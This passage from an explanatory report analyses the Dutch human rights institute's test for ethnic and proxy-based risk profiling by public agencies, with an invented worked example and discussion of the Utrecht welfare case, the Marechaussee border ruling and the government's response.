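| Gain in effectiveness over random checks | A small gain weakens the case for the profile |
| Importance of the rule | Preventing an attack weighs more than detecting welfare fraud |
| Consequences of checking only at random | Serious consequences strengthen the case for the profile |
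| Size of the unequal effect on a group | A larger disparity weighs more heavily against the profile |
| Burden of the check on the individual | A home visit or a search weighs more than a look in a register |
| Risk of stigmatising the group | A likely stigma weighs against the profile |

Even a check that someone never notices may harm them by invading their privacy. The Institute requires an independent reason for using each proxy, so that agencies cannot use one to get around the ban on selecting by race. It expects that profiles with a substantial unequal effect on ethnic groups will very rarely be proportionate.

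### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An agency pays a benefit to 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 have a migration background, and it can check 500 of them. It has tried three methods, often enough to trust the averages:

| Method | Violations found | People with a migration background checked | Others checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 20 | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 400 of 8,000 (5%) |
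| Profile with postcode | 30 | 250 of 2,000 (12.5%) | 250 of 8,000 (3.1%) |
| Profile without postcode | 28 | 120 of 2,000 (6%) | 380 of 8,000 (4.75%) |

When the profile includes postcode, people with a migration background are four times as likely to be checked as others. That is an indirect distinction, so the agency has to justify it. Its aim of enforcing the benefit's rules is legitimate.

The profile as a whole is suitable because it finds 50% more violations than random checks do. Adding postcode raises the number from 28 to 30, which is enough for postcode to pass the second step as worded in the full version. An official who uses the short version might already reject postcode at this step, since two extra violations are hardly a substantial gain.

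Postcode fails the third step because the agency could run the same profile without it. It would then find two fewer violations and check 130 fewer people with a migration background. To still find 30 violations, it could carry out about 36 more checks with the smaller profile, assuming these find violations at the same rate as the first 500. The alternative is therefore slightly less effective or slightly more expensive. The Institute accepts neither as an objection, so the agency must delete postcode.

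The smaller profile also needs a justification, because it still checks 6 percent of people with a migration background and 4.75 percent of the others. The agency should look for another proxy among the remaining criteria. If it cannot remove the difference that way, it has to compare the profile with random checks, about 700 of which would be needed to find 28 violations. Random checks may be a reasonable alternative if the 200 extra checks are searches in a register, but 200 extra home visits may take more resources than the agency has. If so, the profile could pass the third step, and the outcome would depend on the six factors. The modest disparity would favour the profile, but the intrusiveness of the checks would weigh against it, even more so if the violations were minor.

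The agency could not have learned all this from a single trial. A profile no better than chance would still find at least ten more violations than a random sample of the same size in about one trial in sixteen, so the agency could learn almost nothing from a difference of two.

### No fixed thresholds

The example is easy because postcode adds so little. If the profile without postcode had found 24 violations instead of 28, careful officials could disagree about whether it was still a reasonable alternative. The Institute doesn't quantify "substantially" more effective or "marginally" more expensive, and it sets no maximum for the disparity between groups. This is reasonable because society can accept more missed errors on benefit forms than missed planned attacks, but it leaves agencies without a clear target. Some of the people Drouen and colleagues interviewed wanted more clarity or a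 government-wide consensus on how effective a profile must be.

One agency decided that no more than 50 percent of its selections should be correct, because it feared that a higher hit rate would mean it was looking too narrowly at certain groups. But the hit rate does not measure disparity, so an agency has to measure the two separately. In the invented example, only 6 percent of the checks under the profile with postcode uncover a violation, yet that profile has by far the largest disparity. A very accurate profile might use criteria that have nothing to do with origin.

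Under the short version of the Institute's test, an agency may use a profile only if it can answer the final question, whether the benefits outweigh the harm, with a wholehearted yes backed by data and research. Otherwise it must assume that the profile discriminates, and either change the criteria thoroughly or switch to another method, such as random checks. Even after a wholehearted yes, the Institute says only that the profile is "probably" permitted.

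## How courts, critics and the government have responded

The Institute's complete ban on race criteria dates from 2025. Under the 2021 version of the test, an agency could never justify a profile if race was the only or the decisive criterion, if the profile targeted people of a single origin or nationality, or if it made a direct distinction by race in social protection. Outside social protection, for example in policing or border control, race could be one factor among several if the agency had very weighty reasons. Judges, ministers and Amnesty International disagreed about how much this exception allowed.

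### Where the exception came from

The rule goes back to *Timishev v. Russia*, a 2005 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Russian officers, following explicit internal instructions, had turned a man away at a checkpoint because he was Chechen. The court held that a state can never justify a difference in treatment based exclusively or to a decisive extent on ethnic origin. Origin was the only reason in that case, so the judges did not have to decide what applies when it is one of several. In 2016 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in similar words that the police may not select vehicles for traffic checks exclusively or predominantly on the occupants' ethnic features. Dutch courts concluded that origin could lawfully play a smaller part.

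Legal scholars call the "very weighty reasons" test "strict in theory, but fatal in fact", since governments nearly always fail it at the European Court of Human Rights. According to the Institute, convenience is not a very weighty reason, so it is not enough that investigators happen to be able to trace assets in Turkey. But judges give governments more room in social security, immigration and national security, and the two main Dutch cases fell within those fields.

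### The Utrecht benefits case

Welfare recipients in the Netherlands have to report what they own, including assets in other countries. To find undeclared foreign assets, the city of Utrecht selected welfare recipients who were born outside the Netherlands and had recently stayed abroad for more than 28 days. The city drew a random sample of 200 from the 950 people who met these criteria. Of the 200, 124 came from Turkey, 31 from Morocco, 21 from Suriname, 12 from Europe, 2 from the Netherlands Antilles and 10 from the rest of the world. The city investigated the 169 people for whom a search abroad was possible.

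In June 2018 the highest administrative court for social security, the Centrale Raad van Beroep, ruled that the European Convention allowed a city to use country of birth in a profile for selecting welfare recipients whose assets abroad it would investigate. The court accepted that the profile made a distinction by origin and therefore needed very weighty reasons, but it held that applying welfare law correctly was such a reason. It reasoned that searches abroad are complicated and expensive, so the city had good cause to target them, and that a person's country of birth is relevant to where they might own something. It also noted that the profile included travel and did not single out one country. The court considered the difference in treatment small because the city checks all recipients' domestic assets almost continuously and almost unnoticed.

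The argument that Utrecht did not single out a country is weaker than it seems, because 62 percent of the sample came from Turkey. The full list had the same mix of countries, so the random draw did not cause this. Utrecht would have lost if it had written "born in Turkey" into its profile, because the same court forbids profiles that target one origin. The court forbids them because of stigma, and a profile that names Turkey does stigmatise more openly than one that names no country. But both profiles lead to the same investigation for a Turkish-born recipient who travels.

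The Institute was stricter than the court because it applied a different law. The court had tested the profile against the European Convention, which leaves some room for justification. The Institute applied the Equal Treatment Act and concluded that origin may play no part in checks on benefits. Municipalities therefore had a non-binding opinion that forbade the kind of profile a court had permitted.

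The 2025 version is stricter in general, but it reduces this conflict. The Institute now treats a foreign birthplace as a proxy, so it would probably regard Utrecht's profile as an indirect distinction unless the city had deliberately used birthplace to pick out an ethnic group. The city could try to justify an indirect distinction.

### The border police case

The Royal Marechaussee (Koninklijke Marechaussee), a military police force, checks travellers at the border to find people who have no right to stay in the Netherlands. Two citizens and four organisations, including Amnesty International, went to court because officers used ethnicity when choosing whom to check. The claimants asked the court to ban this unconditionally.

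The district court in The Hague refused on 22 September 2021. It reasoned that a traveller's ethnic appearance can be an objective indication of nationality, and so of the chance that the traveller lacks a residence permit, though the link is far from absolute. Officers always combined appearance with other features, such as age, travelling companions, route or flight data. The court also accepted that purely random checks would be much less effective and that no reasonable alternative existed. It acknowledged that an officer could still discriminate in an individual case, for example if the officer could not explain a selection afterwards.

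Two months later, in its briefing *Etnisch profileren en de KMar uitspraak* (2021), the Institute told parliament that the ruling did not give general permission for ethnic profiling. It pointed out that the link between ethnicity and nationality matters only in immigration control, so the police could not rely on the ruling for ordinary checks. It also wanted near-irrefutable proof that using ethnicity was necessary and effective, and a better explanation of why the benefits outweighed the harm to the people concerned. The ruling had also not settled when ethnicity counts as decisive or how to establish that.

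On 14 February 2023 the appeal court, Gerechtshof Den Haag (2023), reversed the judgment. Three days later the justice ministry sent the Marechaussee an instruction, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *opvolging uitspraak gerechtshof d.d. 14 februari 2023 inzake gebruik etniciteit in selectiebeslissingen* (2023). According to the ministry's summary, the court held that an ethnic feature is always decisive when officers use it to select someone, even alongside several other indicators. The force therefore had to stop using race and ethnicity, with no exception for unusual cases. The appeal court left open whether officials might justify using ethnic features to help people at risk of abuses such as human trafficking.

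The justice ministry expected little change in checks on trains, roads and waterways. Officers there check everyone in the compartment, vehicle or vessel they choose, and according to the ministry, race plays no part in the choice. But checking everyone in a car does not prove that, because an officer may have chosen the car after seeing the driver. The Supreme Court's 2016 ruling on traffic checks concerned that kind of choice.

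The state decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, which made the ban final, according to the claimants' law firm, Houthoff, in *Royal Netherlands Military Constabulary finally banned from profiling based on ethnicity* (2023). The Supreme Court therefore did not review the appeal court's reading of "decisive", which differs from its own. In a May 2024 briefing for parliament, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Risicoprofilering* (2024), the Institute wrote that it was not yet clear whether the Supreme Court and the social security court would adopt the appeal court's reading.

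### The argument over a full ban

While the border case was under way, ministers had to decide whether to ban race criteria themselves. The interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, gave the cabinet's position on 14 December 2021, two weeks after the Institute published the first framework. She concluded that the framework did not require a complete ban, and that agencies could use origin in exceptional cases if they proved beyond doubt that this was necessary. They had to keep reassessing this, since a reasonable alternative might become available later. She added in a footnote that officials could, within the law, check certain nationalities more often at particular times and places for operational reasons.

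Ollongren was right that the 2021 version of the framework contained that exception. But the exception was not an argument against a ban, because the Institute had presented the framework only as a legal minimum.

Several MPs wanted stricter rules. In April 2022 Mutluer, Ceder and Van Baarle (2022), in *Motie van het lid Mutluer c.s*, asked the government to have the state commission against discrimination and racism explore a narrower exception, under which agencies could distinguish by race or nationality in a risk profile only to protect or support people. The appeal court later left open a similar exception for potential victims of trafficking. Motions for an outright ban failed to win a majority, but parliament adopted a motion for a study of a ban. The government left both questions to the commission.

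In July 2022 Amnesty called for a legally binding ban on using ethnicity and nationality in profiles meant to find potential offenders. It said agencies kept looking for room to select people on these grounds. Interior minister Bruins Slot replied in October that a ban on using ethnicity was in effect already the norm, and that agencies must not stretch the very limited exception for weighty reasons. She promised to help them apply the framework but did not propose a ban, which left each agency to judge whether its own case was exceptional.

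In January 2023, shortly before the appeal ruling, Amnesty policy officers Abdul-Aliyeva and van Eijk wrote in a law journal article, *Discriminerende risicoprofielen*, that the state was using the framework to defend the absence of a full ban. They partly blamed the Institute's decision tree, in which officials had to answer whether race was the only or decisive criterion. Since only a "yes" led directly to a prohibition, an official could conclude that a smaller role for race might be acceptable. Abdul-Aliyeva and van Eijk thought the Institute had perhaps not intended this. They also found it illogical and unworkable that the same profile could be illegal at a welfare office and possibly legal at the border.

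Their other complaint concerns nationality. They argue that when an agency uses citizenship to predict who breaks rules, it singles out a group by origin, so the law should then treat nationality as race. As an example, they cite a case in which police used number plates to select cars by country of registration. The Supreme Court found only an indirect distinction, although the police were explicitly looking for Central and Eastern Europeans.

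In 2024 the Institute agreed that when citizenship has nothing to do with the rule in question, using it as a criterion amounts in practice to a distinction by race, and agencies must test it as one. The Institute keeps an exception for cases where citizenship is relevant. This is easier to defend than the old exception for race, because some rules apply only to citizens of certain countries.

In May 2023 the cabinet told parliament what it thought the appeal ruling meant for other agencies (Ministeries van Justitie en Veiligheid en Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2023). Amnesty International (2024) called parts of that letter incomplete and incorrect about the ruling's scope and about when agencies could still use race or ethnicity.

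### Is race always decisive?

In the 2025 version, the Institute adopted the appeal court's result for all risk profiles but gave its own reasoning. It argued that, without concrete information, a race criterion rests only on a generalisation about origin, which makes the criterion decisive whatever the other criteria are.

This does not follow as a claim about how much weight the criteria carry. Without concrete information, other criteria still remain alongside race, such as a traveller's route or how they paid for the ticket. These are just as general as race and may carry much more weight.

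Abdul-Aliyeva and van Eijk supply a better argument, which compares people instead of criteria. Take an invented border profile under which officers check everyone who scores at least 50 points:

| Traveller | Route | Ticket paid in cash | Travelling alone | Ethnic appearance | Total | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| B | 25 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 40 | No |
| C | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 50 | Yes |
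| D | 25 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 60 | Yes |

Ethnic appearance provides only a fifth of A's points, but it is the only reason officers check A and not B. It makes no difference for C and D, whom officers would check anyway. If every traveller were like C or D, the agency could delete the criterion without changing who is selected. A race criterion is therefore useful only if it decides what happens to some people.

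This argument makes it unclear why the European court chose such careful words. If a criterion is decisive whenever it changes the outcome for anyone, then "exclusively or to a decisive extent" means no more than "at all". The Supreme Court was evidently thinking about how much race contributed to the whole decision when it wrote "predominantly". Abdul-Aliyeva and van Eijk suspect a translation problem, because the Dutch word *overwegend* can also mean "for the greater part". The European court has not explained the phrase further.

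Taken alone, the comparison would also count against a practice the Institute accepts. When police look for a suspect whom witnesses described as white, skin colour decides whom they stop. The Institute explains that the police are then using race neutrally, because they have specific information about one offender. The lack of such information in a risk profile therefore matters for a different reason than the Institute gives. It shows little about how much race weighs, but it means that the agency's only possible ground for using race is a generalisation about an ethnic group. Together with the comparison between A and B, this makes a good argument for the ban, though a court that reads "decisive" as a matter of proportion could still reject it.

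The Institute was more cautious before it wrote the new framework. Its May 2024 briefing described the appeal court as holding that any use of ethnic features *could* be decisive, whereas the justice ministry had written "always". The Institute added that the difference hardly affected the outcome, because a sufficiently strict test would almost never allow race. Dutch case law gives less reason for confidence in a strict test, since the social security court in 2018 and the district court in 2021 both called for a strict justification and then accepted the profile. An absolute rule prevents this because it has no exception that an agency or a judge could widen.

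For doubtful cases, the Institute proposed in the same briefing that an agency that believed it faced an urgent exception should have to submit its profile to an outside body for a binding human rights review before using it. That would have addressed the weak point in the minister's answer to Amnesty, which left the decision to the agency.

### What agencies have done with the framework

After the first version appeared, Ollongren promised to distribute it throughout central government and to use it in an inventory of profiles that contained origin-related criteria. She and the Institute also agreed that the Institute would train staff at public agencies. In June 2022 the ministry and the Institute met with the police, the Marechaussee, the Tax Administration and the two main social security agencies, SVB and UWV. According to Bruins Slot, the participants had a strong need to learn from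 one another, and the ministry planned a workshop for each organisation on getting rid of discriminatory profiles.

Movisie, an institute for social issues, gave some municipalities a broader training course on discrimination. The Verwey-Jonker Institute, a social research organisation, evaluated the course's effects. In June 2025 the interior minister, Judith Uitermark, told parliament that the evaluation had found municipalities wanted information and practical tools that fitted into their existing programmes against discrimination. She therefore saw no added value in new courses and chose to promote the framework through municipal networks and a trade magazine. The findings she cited do not show whether officials who took the course changed how they select people for checks.

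Uitermark's letter was the government's response to the 2025 version of the framework, which parliament had asked it to implement broadly. She called the framework leading guidance and took seriously the Institute's call for extreme restraint, but maintained that risk profiles are sometimes useful. She described the complete ban on race criteria without objecting to it. In April her civil servants had noted that ministries were still discussing how to apply the stricter rule (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties), and in June she announced a meeting about whether it required policy changes.

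The minister cited several signs of progress, including stricter internal guidelines, more attention to discrimination in training, a government guide to algorithms and a protocol for suspected discrimination by an algorithm. These may help, but she did not name any profile that an agency had changed or withdrawn because of the framework. The Institute was also talking mainly to organisations that had come forward themselves, so their willingness is a poor guide to what the others are doing.

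The best-documented changes had causes other than the Institute's test. The Marechaussee received its instruction because a court had ruled against the state, and the student finance agency stopped using its algorithm after journalists reported on the checks. Even the instruction only establishes what officers may do. Finding out whether they now stop different people would require comparing records of their checks from before and after February 2023.

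Banks are a partial exception, because the Institute could rule on complaints against them itself. After its two 2024 rulings on sanctions screening (2024-62 and 2024-63), it used the framework to discuss sanctions and money-laundering checks with the organisations responsible for financial services. Uitermark reported in June 2025 that almost all of these organisations had begun to change their approach. She gave no figures on whether customers of foreign origin now face fewer checks.
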